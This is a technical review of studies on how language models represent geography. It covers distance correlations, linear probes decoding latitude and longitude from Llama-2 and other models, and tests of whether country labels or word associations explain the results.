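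Zhou and colleagues attribute the difference to how often each name occurs in the training text. The activation for a frequent word varies more from sentence to sentence. They measured the radius of the smallest ball that contains ten of a word's activations, and it correlated at 0.63 with the logarithm of the word's frequency. Frequent names therefore spread over more of the space, and rare ones crowd together. The pattern persisted when every country's name appeared in identical sentences, and in a version of BERT trained on 104 more languages.

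Decoupes, Interdonato and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluation of geographical distortions in language models*, found something that looks like the opposite. They tested ten models, from BERT to Llama 3, and concluded that places in Africa, Eastern Europe and Southeast Asia are too far from the rest of the world in the models' vectors, while Oceania is too close. Their index for the three largest cities in each country is

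GDI = (1 + D_sem) / (1 + D_geo)

where D_sem is one minus the cosine similarity and D_geo is distance on the ground, scaled to run from 0 to 1. A value above 1 means that the vectors are too far apart. Decoupes and colleagues suspect that cities in neglected regions rarely appear together in the training text and more often appear alongside foreign cities.

Both findings can be true, since one is about country names and the other is about cities. The studies also handle multi-token names differently. Zhou and colleagues kept only the first token's activation, while Decoupes and colleagues averaged the vectors of all the tokens.

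But part of the second result may come from the index itself. If a model's cosines are all close to 0.9, as in several rows of the table above, D_sem is about 0.1 everywhere and the index depends almost entirely on remoteness. A European city at an average scaled distance of 0.3 from other cities would get 1.1 / 1.3 = 0.85, and an Australian one at 0.6 would get 1.1 / 1.6 = 0.69. Oceania would seem too close even if the model encoded no geography. This can't explain why Eastern Europe appears isolated and Western Europe doesn't, because their average distances from the rest of the world are similar.

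Studies of more recent models also find regional differences, though they mostly measure answers or decoded coordinates. *CARTE* (2026) tested 35 models on questions about France and found a gap of twelve percentage points in accuracy between the best-known and least-known regions. In *Determinants of Geographic Information Quality in Large Language Models*, Decoupes and Guille (2026) asked models for the coordinates of French towns. Some Mistral and Llama models left out the minus sign for longitudes west of Greenwich, which put towns in Brittany east of the meridian, with the westernmost towns furthest east. This error in writing coordinates doesn't necessarily mean that Brittany is in the wrong place in the activations.

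### Adding location to the training

Developers can supply locations directly if ordinary text gives a model only a rough sense of distance. Srinivasagan and Georges (2026) did this for 820 German railway stations in *Location-Aware Language Models via Secondary Embeddings*. They had language models write 5,965 descriptions of train journeys and inserted each station's latitude and longitude after its name. They then trained several existing models for about 15 minutes to fill in hidden station names, with the coordinates still visible.

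Hiding station names raised the correlation between straight-line distances in the model and distances on the ground from 0.32 to 0.45 for the basic BERT and from 0.30 to 0.55 for the large one. The correlation barely changed in a very small BERT, and multilingual models showed little or no consistent gain. Hiding random tokens instead helped less, with the large BERT reaching only 0.36. Scores on general language tests stayed about the same.

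However, Srinivasagan and Georges do not report testing the models on stations left out of the training, so the models may have memorised where each station is without learning anything about other places. They also do not report training a model on the same journeys without coordinates, so some of the improvement could come from stations on the same line appearing together in the journey descriptions.

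In *Geographic Adaptation of Pretrained Language Models*, Hofmann, Glavaš and colleagues (2022) used a less direct signal and a better control. They continued training a BERT model for Bosnian, Croatian, Montenegrin and Serbian on 80,000 social media posts. For each hidden word, the model had to predict both the word and the longitude and latitude of the post's sender. A control model trained on the same posts but predicted only the words.

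They then compared the distances between five Croatian and five Serbian cities with the cosine distances between the cities' vectors. After five passes through the data, the correlation was 0.124 for the control and 0.845 for the geographically trained model. After 25 passes, it was 0.577 and 0.881. A plot of the first two principal components, rotated to fit, resembled the map of the ten cities, so geographic position had become prominent in the vectors as well.

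The training also brought city names closer to local vocabulary. Croatian cities became strongly associated with western forms such as *lijepo* ("nice") and Serbian cities with eastern forms such as *lepo*. A model could learn this contrast by separating the two countries, without placing any city correctly within its country.

### How clusters can produce a correlation

For the same ten cities, country alone can produce a correlation of about 0.67 between a model's distances and the real ones. Suppose a model assigns a distance of 0 to any two cities in the same country and 1 to any two in different countries. Its distances don't reflect that Rijeka is nearer to Zagreb than to Osijek. But the real distances average about 195 kilometres within a country and about 390 kilometres across the border, and the same-or-different label explains about 44 percent of their variance. The correlation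 is the square root of that share.

The imaginary model's correlation is higher than the control model's 0.577, so the control's score gives no evidence of order inside either country. Even if the imaginary model could space Croatian cities more widely than Serbian ones, its correlation would reach only about 0.68. The model with geographic training scored 0.881, so that training must have taught it more than which country each city is in.

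Most pairs of cities in a worldwide list are in different countries, so country labels explain less of the agreement between the two sets of distances, but larger groups based on language, culture or continent can explain it instead. In *Geographic and Geopolitical Biases of Language Models*, Faisal and Anastasopoulos (2023) identified the units in the multilingual model BLOOM that responded most strongly to each country, and linked countries that shared many of them. Latin American, African and European countries formed recognisable groups, but Australia and New Zealand were grouped with Canada. Shared language and culture raise the agreement with the map for Latin America but lower it for these Commonwealth countries, and a correlation of distances combines both effects into one number. City names can also affect the correlation, because San Diego, San Jose and San Francisco share a token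 and are all in California.

Correlations with distance also arise without any text. *AlphaEarth distinguishes cities but compresses urban variation* (2026) compared 992 cities using vectors from satellite data. The vectors grew less alike with distance, mainly over the first 5,000 kilometres, and distance explained about 41 percent of the variation between pairs in tests on held-out cities. Neighbouring cities presumably look alike from above because they share a climate and a style of building. Similarly, a language model could give Lyon and Geneva similar vectors because people write similar things about them.

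As with CKA, the chance level of some correlations is well above zero. Cowley, Lau and colleagues (2026), in *How Relations Impose Embedding-Space Structure*, compared how a small Google model arranges words for states of water with how it arranges temperatures. They correlated differences between pairs of words and got 0.62, but shuffling the labels still gave 0.31 on average, because differences that share a word are similar.

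To check whether a correlation comes only from cities clustering by country, researchers can shuffle city names within each country or calculate a separate correlation for each country. Decoupes and colleagues calculated separate correlations by continent, which still mixes many countries and languages. Five Croatian and five Serbian cities allow 14,400 shuffles within the two countries, enough to test whether a model's activations reflect how the cities are arranged within each country.

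## Decoding latitude and longitude from place names

A linear probe can isolate information about a place's position, whereas a correlation of distances is also affected by size, fame and language. Gurnee and Tegmark applied linear probes to much larger models than Liétard and colleagues used, and to ten times as many places. Many later studies start from Gurnee and Tegmark's results.

### The places and the scores

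They took their 39,585 world places from DBpedia, a database built from Wikipedia, and kept only places whose English Wikipedia article had at least 5,000 views from 2018 to 2020. The list mixes towns, natural features and structures. It leans towards the English-speaking world and includes far more railway stations from the United Kingdom than from any other country.

About a quarter of the names, such as "Dallas County, Iowa", ended in a state or province. Gurnee and Tegmark rearranged these as "Iowa's Dallas County" so that the last token would not be a state name. But the last token can still attend to "Iowa", so for these places the text already contains much of the answer.

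Their second list has 29,997 places in the mainland United States, including counties, zip codes and colleges. There are 31 Washington Counties, so they removed duplicate names unless one place with that name had at least twice the population of the next largest.

They ran each name through three sizes of Llama-2 and fitted ridge probes to the activations at every layer. They also tried a more flexible probe, a small neural network with 256 hidden units. The table gives R² on held-out places at a layer 60 percent of the way through each model.

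| Model | World, linear | World, nonlinear | US, linear | US, nonlinear |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 0.881 | 0.897 | 0.799 | 0.819 |
| Llama-2-13B | 0.896 | 0.916 | 0.825 | 0.824 |
| Llama-2-70B | 0.911 | 0.926 | 0.864 | 0.869 |

An R² of 0.911 still leaves a typical (root-mean-square) error of √(1 − 0.911) = 0.30 times the standard deviation of the true coordinates. Barenholtz repeated the world test on Llama-2-7B, chose the layer without looking at the test places, and got an R² of 0.87, compared with 0.88 in the original. Among test places that also had an entry in a separate set of Wikipedia-based vectors, half of the predictions fell within 758 kilometres of the true location. That is usually enough to tell Spain from Poland, but not Madrid from Lisbon, which are about 500 kilometres apart. For the tenth of test places without such an entry, R² was only about 0.7.

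R² compares errors with the spread of the true values, and places within one country are less spread out, so the probe can score lower for the United States without being less precise there. A typical latitude error of 2 degrees gives an R² of 0.99 if the true latitudes have a standard deviation of 20 degrees, but 0.84 if the standard deviation is 5 degrees.

### Where in the model the layout appears

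The scores rise smoothly through the first half of the layers and then level off. Gurnee and Tegmark started at the first layer, so their curves don't show how well a probe can predict location before the model does any processing. Barenholtz included layer 0 for Llama-2-7B, where the activation is just the stored vector for the last token. The probe gets an R² of 0.49 for latitude and 0.56 for longitude there, and 0.88 for both at layer 24.

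The layer-0 score is surprisingly high for a vector that usually represents only a fragment of the name, but some fragments hint at the location. A place whose name ends in "County" is probably in the United States, and one whose name ends in "shire" is probably in England. So the last token already allows a rough guess, and the later layers improve on it.

Gurnee and Tegmark also probed six Pythia models, with 160 million to 6.9 billion parameters. Larger models did better in both families, but Llama-2 did much better than Pythia. Gurnee and Tegmark suspect that the amount of training text explains the gap, since Llama-2 was trained on about 2 trillion tokens and Pythia on 300 billion. The families also differ in other ways, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of training text.

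### Testing the form of the representation

The nonlinear probe has over a million adjustable weights on Llama-2-7B, compared with about 8,000 for the linear one, but it improves R² by at most 0.02. Gurnee and Tegmark take this as strong evidence that the models represent location linearly, "or at the very least" that location is linearly decodable. The test supports the weaker claim, because a linear probe reads only a projection of the activations, and the projection can be an undistorted map even if the activations lie on a curved surface. The gain is also about as large as the 0.015 gain on the world list from increasing model size from 7 to 13 billion parameters, so if one difference is meaningful, the other probably is too.

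To test whether the layout depends on context, they put different texts before each name. Adding "What is the latitude and longitude of" made little or no difference, and neither did a hint that the place was in the United States. They had expected something like this, because a model processes a name before any question that follows it, so it is useful for the name's activations to contain information relevant to any question that might come next.

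Putting ten random tokens before the name lowered the scores more than expected. Writing the name in capitals also lowered them, though less. Capitals usually change how the tokenizer splits a name, which probably makes it harder for the early layers to combine the pieces into a known place. The layout is therefore robust to sensible rewording but not to noise.

Another test checks whether cities and natural features share one map. A model could have one direction for the latitude of cities and an unrelated one for the latitude of lakes, and a probe trained on both would add them together. Gurnee and Tegmark therefore held out one type of place at a time and measured proximity error, which is 0.5 at chance.

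For Llama-2-70B, leaving a type of place out of the probe's training data raised the average error on that type from 0.113 to 0.147 on the world list and from 0.173 to 0.203 on the US list. If each type had its own unrelated directions, the error on a held-out type should have been close to 0.5, so most of the layout is shared. Gurnee and Tegmark never held out the most common type, which on the world list is populated places, so the test shows transfer from towns to rarer types of place but not the reverse. The shared part could also consist of country labels, since a lake and a town can both be "in France". They held out whole countries to examine that possibility.

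### Which components hold the map

To limit how much a probe could memorise, Gurnee and Tegmark projected the activations onto their k largest principal components and fitted a new probe to those k numbers. This also tests how prominent position is in the activations, because a probe can only work with a small k if position accounts for a fair amount of the variance.

The first several components separated types of place, so a plot of the top two would not look like a map. With more components, the rank correlation between predicted and true coordinates rose much faster than R². Gurnee and Tegmark infer that roughly the top dozen components contain position, and that the probe needs the others to convert the model's own coordinate system into degrees.

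Part of that gap arises because, for a well-calibrated linear fit, R² is the square of the ordinary correlation between predictions and true values. A correlation of 0.7 therefore gives an R² of 0.49, while the rank correlation for bell-shaped data is about 0.68. The two scores would differ in this way even if the model stored plain latitude and longitude with some noise, so only a larger gap would suggest a distorted coordinate system.

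In theory, later components should add detail. Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues (2026) derive how quickly a probe's error should fall as it gets more components in *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations*. In their main example, historical years, the early components vary slowly along the timeline and the later ones oscillate faster, which sharpens the estimate. Gurnee and Tegmark conjecture that models have a mesh of reference points at several scales and represent each place as a mixture of the nearest ones.

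Barenholtz's results suggest that a few hundred components are enough to decode latitude and longitude. On Llama-2-7B, a probe using 300 of the 4,096 components reached an R² of 0.86 for latitude and 0.87 for longitude, at most 0.02 below the probe that used all of them.

Position therefore accounts for more variance than most other information in the activations, but less than the type of place. This ranking depends on the list of places as well as the model. If the list contained only cities, the components that separate cities from lakes and bridges would disappear, and position would rank higher.

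As with the four towns, a high probe score doesn't show that the activations preserve distances. Suppose position contributes 10 percent of the average squared distance between activations and unrelated features contribute the other 90 percent. If the two contributions vary independently from pair to pair, each in proportion to its size, a probe could still reach an R² of 1, but the correlation between squared distances in the activations and in the layout would be only 0.1 / √(0.1² + 0.9²) ≈ 0.11.

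A high score also doesn't show that the model uses the layout. Gurnee and Tegmark write that the probe might combine simpler features, and that the model might use only those. Their scores establish that a probe can read the layout to within several hundred kilometres for a typical place.

### Small models and uneven errors

Models with far fewer parameters than Llama-2 also encode the layout, but less accurately. Godey, de la Clergerie and Sagot (2024), in *On the Scaling Laws of Geographical Representation in Language Models*, probed ten families of models with nearly the same list of world places. They put each name into the question "Where is X in the world?" and used the activation at the name's last token. Within families, R² rose steadily with model size. Training also mattered. BERT-large, with 336 million parameters, matched a Pythia model three times its size, and the multilingual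 models did somewhat worse than comparable ones.

Larger models also have longer activations, which could help the probe even if they contained no more geographic information. Godey and colleagues tried to rule this out by joining each activation to a copy of itself, which doubled its length and slightly lowered the scores. But a copy gives a linear probe no new information, so the scores could hardly have risen. Barenholtz's comparison is more convincing because it used 300 components from each model, and Llama-2-7B still scored higher, at 0.86 and 0.87, than Pythia-2.8B, at 0.74 and 0.78.

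Godey and colleagues also asked whether larger models close the gap between well-known and neglected regions. The average error fell on every continent as models grew, but the errors became more unequal across countries. They measured inequality with the Gini coefficient, which economists use for incomes:

G = Σ |xᵢ − xⱼ| / (N Σ xᵢ)

where the x's are the average squared errors of N countries and the first sum runs over all ordered pairs. This measures relative inequality, so it can rise while every country improves. If the errors of two countries fall from 10 and 20 to 4 and 12, G rises from 0.33 to 0.5. Larger models are therefore better everywhere, but they improve most, in relative terms, where they were already good.

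For the Pythia models, Godey and colleagues could compare the errors with how often country names appeared in a sample of the training text. Places in countries that were named more often tended to have smaller errors, though the correlation was mild and not significant for the smallest model. A place's population was unrelated to its error.

### Quantization, instruction tuning and the wording of the question

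The models people use have often been instruction-tuned and quantized. Instruction tuning trains a model further so that it follows requests. Quantization stores the model's weights less precisely to save memory. With 4 bits, each weight can take only 16 values before rescaling. Decoupes and Guille tested both steps on the 1,000 most populous towns in France, using Llama, Mistral and Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters. They fitted probes to the last layer on 100 towns and tested them on the other 900.

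Probe scores generally improved with model size from 0.5 to 32 billion parameters in models with the usual 16-bit weights. Cutting the weights to 4 bits consistently made the scores worse. The 70-billion-parameter Llama models and the 72-billion-parameter Qwen model fit on the researchers' hardware only at 4 bits, and they scored no better, and sometimes worse, than 16-bit models with 7 or 14 billion parameters.

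Quantization may explain only part of this last result. A Llama model of that size has 8,192 numbers in each activation, and 100 towns may be too few to fit a probe on that many. Without a 16-bit run of the same models, it is hard to tell how much of the loss comes from rounding rather than from the probe.

Instruction tuning had a less consistent effect. Llama models gave better probe scores before instruction tuning than after. Mistral and Qwen models showed no clear difference, except for the first version of Mistral 7B. Decoupes and Guille suggest that tuning Llama either disturbed the linear arrangement or diluted the geographic information to make room for conversational skills. A nonlinear probe could help distinguish the two, since it might still recover a layout that is no longer linear, but they leave that to future work.

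"City Layouts in Language Model Activations" recommends avoiding instruction-tuned models for geographic facts. For Mistral and Qwen, the evidence for this comes more from the models' written answers than from probes. When asked directly for coordinates, most larger models were more accurate in their untuned versions, and the best, Mistral-Small-24B, had an average error of 87 kilometres. Among models with fewer than 7 billion parameters, only the tuned versions gave usable answers.

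Unlike Gurnee and Tegmark, Decoupes and Guille found that the prompt mattered a great deal. Asking where a town was, or what its coordinates were, consistently gave better probe scores than the bare name. Asking for coordinates in French usually worked best. The two findings may be compatible. "Nice", "Tours" and "Lens" are English words as well as French towns, and adding "the city of" removes the ambiguity. Decoupes and Guille also probed only the last layer, where the activation is used to predict the next token. After a bare name, that token could be almost anything, and coordinates may not help much to predict it.

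### Photographs and commercial models

Experiments with photographs support this explanation. In *Textual Supervision Enhances Geospatial Representations in Vision-Language Models*, Locatelli, Tonucci and colleagues (2026) fitted the same kind of ridge probe to Qwen2.5-VL, Gemma 3 and LLaVA-1.5, language models that also accept images. They used 5,000 photographs of landmarks and 5,000 from Flickr, and limited each set to five photographs per area so that Europe and North America would not dominate.

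Without any text, the geographic signal stopped improving partway through the language layers. In Gemma it declined, in some cases until R² was negative. When Locatelli and colleagues added a request to guess the photograph's latitude and longitude, the decline in Gemma became much smaller, and Qwen's R² on landmarks rose to as much as 0.88. The probe read the last token of the input, which comes after the request, so the model may already have been computing its answer. In Gurnee and Tegmark's test, the probe read the place name instead.

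Training on text also seems to help. Models trained only on images mostly averaged below 0.3 across types of photograph, while the larger models trained on both images and text averaged above 0.4. Even a small version of CLIP, which learns to match images with captions, did better on average than DINOv2-giant, a much larger model trained only on images. This is presumably partly because captions often name the place in a picture.

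For Qwen2.5-VL, a probe limited to a tenth of the numbers in each activation kept 90 percent of its best score. Locatelli and colleagues chose the numbers with the largest probe weights rather than those that varied most, so this result doesn't show that position is prominent in the activations.

Chu, Wang and colleagues (2026) probe newer models in *From Geographic Memory to Spatial Generalization in Large Language Models*. They study gpt-oss-20b, Qwen3.5-9B and Gemma-4-12B layer by layer, though at the scale of single cities. All of these models are openly released, which gives researchers the access to activations that this kind of probe needs.

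Companies do sell access to embedding models, which turn a whole text into one output vector, and Feuerstein, Klimkowski and colleagues (2026), in *Recovering Temporal and Geographic Signals from Language Model Embeddings*, looked for geography in those vectors without training a probe. They chose two pairs of places at opposite extremes, such as far north and far south, and added up the differences between their vectors to get an axis:

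d = Σ (p₁ − p₂)

They then ranked other places by the cosine between each place's vector and d. Because so few examples set the direction, the method has little room to memorise a map.

On a hand-picked list of famous places, a Google model put about 90 percent of pairs in the right order from west to east (a Kendall's τ of 0.795) and about 81 percent in the right order from north to south (0.615). The correlations with the true coordinates were 0.94 for longitude and 0.80 for latitude. The method gives an order rather than coordinates, so Feuerstein and colleagues had to scale the results to the known range of latitudes and longitudes to draw a map. Stonehenge and Machu Picchu appeared close to their true positions. The Statue of Liberty appeared far from New York, perhaps because it has replicas around the world or because "statue" and "liberty" are common words.

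## Whether word associations and country membership explain the decoding

Critics have offered two explanations for the decoding results, neither of which requires the model to contain a map. One is that the model stores only which country each place is in, and the probe learns where the countries are. The other is that the layout is a by-product of the words that appear near each place name, in which case much simpler systems than language models should have it too. Both could be true, since the words near a place name are good predictors of its country.

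### A map built from country labels

Gurnee and Tegmark themselves raise the possibility that country membership explains the decoding. If the activations contain a separate marker for each country, a probe can place both Lyon and Lille at the centre of France by giving the French marker the right weights. The model itself would have no layout of countries, because its markers for Belgium and Japan would be equally far from its marker for France.

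Such a probe would score very well. Barenholtz tested a predictor that is given each place's true country and outputs the average position of that country's training places. Its R² is 0.96 for latitude and 0.97 for longitude, higher than the 0.911 of the probe on Llama-2-70B. Only 3 or 4 percent of the variation in this list's coordinates is within countries, so locating every place perfectly within its country could add no more than 0.03 or 0.04 to R².

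Some evidence suggests that models have separate country information of this kind. *MIB* (2025), a benchmark for methods that locate information inside models, includes a test in which researchers try to change a city's country, continent or language without changing the other two. The methods could generally find and separate the three. This makes the markers plausible but doesn't rule out a map, since a model could have both.

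*From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry* (Prieto, Stevinson and colleagues, 2026) names the two possibilities. A presence-coding feature marks whether something is the case, such as being in France, while a value-coding feature holds a quantity, such as latitude. The paper formally defines a feature as value-coding if a linear function of the activations approximates the quantity with low error. Latitude would meet that definition even if the activations contained only country markers, so the definition can't settle the dispute by itself.

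Their experiment with US cities gives a clearer case. They trained a small network to give the relative position of pairs of cities, such as Seattle being north-west of Denver, and found the directions that encode each city's coordinates. The network's accuracy fell from 98 to 93 percent when they kept only those directions, and to 22 percent when they removed only those directions. The network therefore relied on coordinates rather than on a collection of labels, but its task was designed to reward the use of coordinates.

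### Holding out whole countries

If a model has only unrelated country markers, a probe trained without French places can't map the marker for France to a location. Gurnee and Tegmark therefore trained probes that each left out one country, then tested each probe on the country it left out. They did the same with states on their US list. The table gives the average proximity error, for which lower is better and random guessing gives 0.5.

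| Model | Country included | Country held out | State included | State held out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 0.071 | 0.170 | 0.144 | 0.192 |
| Llama-2-13B | 0.068 | 0.156 | 0.144 | 0.189 |
| Llama-2-70B | 0.071 | 0.164 | 0.121 | 0.188 |

The error for countries more than doubles but stays far below 0.5, the error expected from random guessing. That standard is too lenient, because if the activations held only unrelated country markers, the probe would put every place in the missing country near the middle of its training data, which is better than guessing at random. If places were spread evenly along a line, always guessing the middle would give an average proximity error of 0.375. The number for the real list would differ, but 0.164 is low enough to suggest that the activations contain more than unrelated country markers.

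Gurnee and Tegmark plotted the predictions and found that the probe usually put the missing country in the right direction but at the wrong distance. They interpret this as "weak evidence" that the model has learned features for position, and that the probe memorises how to convert the model's coordinates into degrees.

They also point out that a hierarchy of labels could produce the same result if some labels cross national borders. Suppose the model has a label for Iberia as well as one for Portugal. A probe trained without Portugal would still learn from Spanish cities that the Iberia label means south-western Europe, and would put Lisbon roughly in Spain. The predicted direction would be right, and neither the model nor the probe would need a continuous map.

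Larger models did little better than smaller ones on countries and states missing from the probe's training data, although they had higher R² scores under random splits. On the US list, going from 7 to 70 billion parameters lowered the error from 0.144 to 0.121 when the training data included other places in the same state, but only from 0.192 to 0.188 when it didn't. Much of the larger model's extra accuracy therefore depends on having those places in the training data.

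### The same test on word vectors

Some readers suspected early on that word associations could explain the decoded map. In *muddles about models*, a reply to Gurnee and Tegmark, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus accepted the results but denied that correlations with space amount to a model of it. *There is a globe in your LLM* (jacob_drori, 2024) reported a similar result for Llama 3, and one commenter suspected that simple statistical associations between nearby place names would produce something like it. Another, gwern, replied that if Word2Vec also learns geography, one can conclude either that language models are doing nothing special or that Word2Vec learns more about the world than people assumed.

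Barenholtz tested the idea on Gurnee and Tegmark's world places, using their training and test sets. The static vectors came from GloVe, Word2Vec and fastText, which give each word one fixed vector based on the words that appear near it in text. For a name with several words, such as "New York", Barenholtz averaged the words' vectors. Linear probes on the resulting vectors reached an R² of 0.50 for GloVe, 0.56 for Word2Vec and 0.59 for fastText. These scores cover only the 85 to 92 percent of names that had at least one word with a vector.

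Averaging is at a disadvantage because it gives the French capital and the town in Texas the same vector for "Paris." To avoid this, Barenholtz also used Wikipedia2Vec, which learns vectors for Wikipedia articles as well as for words. The two places have separate articles and so separate vectors, which Barenholtz calls entity vectors. The table compares the methods on the 5,984 test places that have an entity vector.

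| Representation | R², latitude | R², longitude | Median error (km) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GloVe, averaged words | 0.48 | 0.55 | 3,480 |
| fastText, averaged words | 0.59 | 0.62 | 3,038 |
| Wikipedia2Vec, averaged words | 0.61 | 0.66 | 2,879 |
| Wikipedia2Vec, entity vectors | 0.79 | 0.79 | 2,448 |
| Pythia-2.8B | 0.77 | 0.81 | 1,192 |
| Llama-2-7B | 0.89 | 0.90 | 758 |

Within Wikipedia2Vec, having the right article raises R² by 0.18 for latitude and 0.13 for longitude. The entity vectors then match Pythia-2.8B on R² but fall about 0.1 short of Llama-2-7B.

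Pythia's median error is half that of the entity vectors, although their R² scores are nearly the same. R² depends on squared errors, so a few very large errors can cancel the benefit of many accurate predictions. Pythia presumably places most names fairly well but places some on the wrong continent, perhaps because of confusion between places. The entity vectors are typically less accurate but produce fewer very large errors, which keeps their R² close to Pythia's.

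Part of the transformers' advantage over averaged word vectors could come from combining the tokens of multi-token names. Barenholtz tested this by averaging the models' own input vectors over each name's tokens, which raised the scores only to between 0.52 and 0.60, about the level of the static vectors. Most of the improvement therefore comes from what the layers do with the name.

The transformers' activations also seem to include nearly all of the location information in the static vectors. Adding the static vectors to the activations raised R² by at most 0.01. In Llama-2-7B, removing the part of the activations that the static vectors could predict took out at most a third of the variance but lowered R² from 0.88 to between 0.27 and 0.39. Removing the same amount of variance along random directions made almost no difference.

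### The words that carry the signal

To find out what a probe on static vectors might be using, Barenholtz measured how similar the GloVe vectors of 15,923 common words were to those of 33,500 places, then correlated each word's similarities with the places' latitude and longitude.

The words for longitude are easy to interpret. Places further east are closer to British spellings, such as "learnt", "organising" and "centred". Places further west are closer to words tied to American universities and cities, such as "ucla", "purdue" and "anaheim". The list's bias towards the English-speaking world probably contributes to this pattern, because Britain, India and Australia all lie east of the United States and use different spellings from it.

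For latitude, the southern words include "mozambican", "madagascar", "australians" and "dengue". The northern ones are a strange mixture of academic words ("theorem"), companies ("xerox") and politicians ("hastert"), and Barenholtz doesn't try to interpret them. The words were picked because they had the most extreme correlations, so some may be there by chance. The strongest correlations are about 0.45, and none of the words is a coordinate.

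Barenholtz also removed the directions spanned by 68 country names, which make up 20 of GloVe's 300 dimensions. This lowered R² for latitude by 0.095, from 0.47, compared with an average drop of 0.032 for similar sets of random words. Removing climate words or names of regions and continents also lowered R² for latitude more than removing random words did, but removing words such as "north" and "south" didn't. Most of the signal remained after each removal, so it must be spread over many kinds of words.

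Country names looked much more important in an earlier version of the paper, where removing them lowered R² for latitude by 0.41 on a set of 100 world cities. But only about 20 of those cities were in the test set, so the result on 33,500 places is more reliable. In the earlier version, a city's similarity to "cold" minus its similarity to "warm" also correlated at 0.61 with latitude, which shows that even two words can give a rough estimate of latitude.

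### Order within countries

A map should put Lille north of Lyon as well as France north of Algeria. To measure accuracy within countries, Barenholtz subtracted each country's average from the true and predicted coordinates of its cities and correlated the remainders. If a probe placed every city at its country's centre, its predictions would have no remaining variation to correlate.

The within-country correlation for Llama-2-7B was 0.35 for latitude and 0.23 for longitude. Pythia reached 0.20 and 0.12, while GloVe's correlations were close to zero (0.06 and 0.05). The language models do better than GloVe, but the probe on Llama-2 accounts for only about 12 percent of the within-country variation in latitude (0.35 squared). For places that have entity vectors, those vectors reached 0.25 for latitude and 0.11 for longitude, compared with 0.36 and 0.24 for Llama-2.

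Within continents, Llama-2's ordering of places by latitude has a correlation of 0.80, compared with 0.33 for GloVe. The predictor given only the country reaches 0.92, so most of Llama-2's ordering could come from identifying the right country.

Barenholtz also replaced each of Llama-2's predictions with the average prediction for all places in the same true country. This discards all variation in the predictions within a country, yet R² rose from 0.88 to 0.93 for latitude and 0.94 for longitude. The replacement also corrects some mistakes because it uses the true country label, so a French village that the probe had placed in Quebec moves back to France. The improvement combines the effects of correcting such mistakes and removing detail within countries, and doesn't show which matters more.

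The low correlations within countries partly reflect how the probe was trained. Minimising error over the whole world does little to make a probe arrange towns correctly within France, because positions within countries account for only 3 or 4 percent of the variance. Barenholtz's next experiment keeps the probe from reducing its error by separating countries. It uses a regression to predict the activations from country alone, subtracts the prediction, and trains a new probe on the remainder.

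Subtracting the country averages from the activations lowers overall R² to 0.01 or less. A perfect map would give nearly the same result, so this drop is not strong support for the country explanation. If the activations contained only each place's exact latitude and longitude, the subtraction would leave each place's offset from the centre of its country, and a probe on those offsets could account for at most 3 or 4 percent of the variation in the original coordinates.

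The order within countries is more informative, because an exact map would reproduce it perfectly and country labels alone would not reproduce it at all. For Llama-2-7B, the correlation rose to 0.55 for latitude and 0.53 for longitude, and for Pythia it rose to 0.47 and 0.49. The activations contain considerably more of this order than the worldwide probe extracted. Some of it overlaps with word associations. Removing the remaining static information as well lowered Llama-2's correlations to 0.46 and 0.39, while removing random directions left them at 0.54 and 0.52.

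Gurnee and Tegmark's separate probes for the United States support the same conclusion. Every place on their US list is in the same country, so country labels can't distinguish one from another, yet Llama-2-7B's R² of 0.799 corresponds to a correlation of about 0.89 between predicted and true coordinates. This is much higher than 0.55, though the lists differ and the US probe had thousands of examples from one large country.

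State membership could still explain the decoding, however. Many functions of position that Modell found in Llama-2-7B picked out single states, and some names on the lists include the state, as in "Iowa's Dallas County". A probe could place each town at the centre of its state, just as it could place each city at the centre of its country. Ruling this out would require measuring whether the probe orders towns correctly within states, and then perhaps within counties. As the regions get smaller, a hierarchy of regions becomes hard to distinguish from a map with limited resolution.

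### When a whole continent is missing

Holding out a continent removes the neighbouring countries that could help a probe place a missing country. Barenholtz held out Africa, the Americas, Asia, Europe and Oceania in turn, then pooled the predictions to calculate R². Every representation did worse than guessing the average position. Llama-2-7B scored −0.22 for latitude and −0.64 for longitude, compared with 0.89 for both under a random split. GloVe scored −0.52 and −0.89, and the entity vectors scored −0.03 and −0.68.

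For places in the Americas, Llama-2's median error in longitude was 152.5 degrees, compared with about 8 degrees for all places under a random split. For places in Asia, the median error in latitude was much smaller, at 6.5 degrees. Other continents cover most of the same latitudes as Asia, but few places outside the Americas share their longitudes, so the probe had to extrapolate to them.

This result counts against the idea that Llama-2 has one direction for latitude and another for longitude, each working the same way everywhere. If it did, a probe could learn them from four continents and apply them to the fifth. The result doesn't rule out a curved map, because a linear probe fitted to one part of a curve can be very inaccurate on another part. Longitude is especially hard to fit with a linear probe because it jumps from 180 to −180 degrees in the middle of the Pacific.

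The successes with missing countries are consistent with the failures with missing continents. Regional labels would explain both, since Portugal shares labels with Spain but the Americas share few with anywhere else. A bent map would also explain both, because a short gap in a curve is easier to fill than a long one. The choice of score matters too, because placing a country in the right direction but at the wrong distance raises proximity error relatively little but lowers R² a lot.

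### What counts as a fair baseline

Garg (2026), in *How High Is 0.6?*, tested an even simpler baseline than word vectors, using only the spelling of each name. It counts every run of two to four characters, so "Lyon" contributes "ly", "yo", "on", "lyo", "yon" and "lyon". Predictors trained on these counts reached an R² of 0.61 on the world list and 0.46 on the US list. The world score is slightly higher than the averaged word vectors' scores, though Garg also allowed nonlinear predictors. Spelling can reveal a name's language or a suffix such as "-shire", which may be enough to locate the place roughly.

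Garg then asks how much of the remaining room for improvement a probe on the language model recovers:

share recovered = (R² − baseline) / (1 − baseline)

For Llama-2-7B on the world list, this gives (0.881 − 0.61) / (1 − 0.61) = 0.69. The share ranges from 63 to 77 percent across the published Llama-2 probes on both lists. Garg concludes that spelling can't explain the world-scale results.

The same formula gives a smaller share when the baseline is stronger. Llama-2-7B recovers about half of the remainder if the baseline is the entity vectors' R² of 0.79, and the share is negative if the baseline is the predictor given the true country. The spelling baseline tests whether the model adds anything to the letters in the name, while the entity-vector baseline tests whether it adds anything to the associations of a place that someone has already identified. Garg's result therefore counts against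 the explanation that the names give the locations away, but it leaves open the possibility that the model identifies the country and the probe maps that country to a location.

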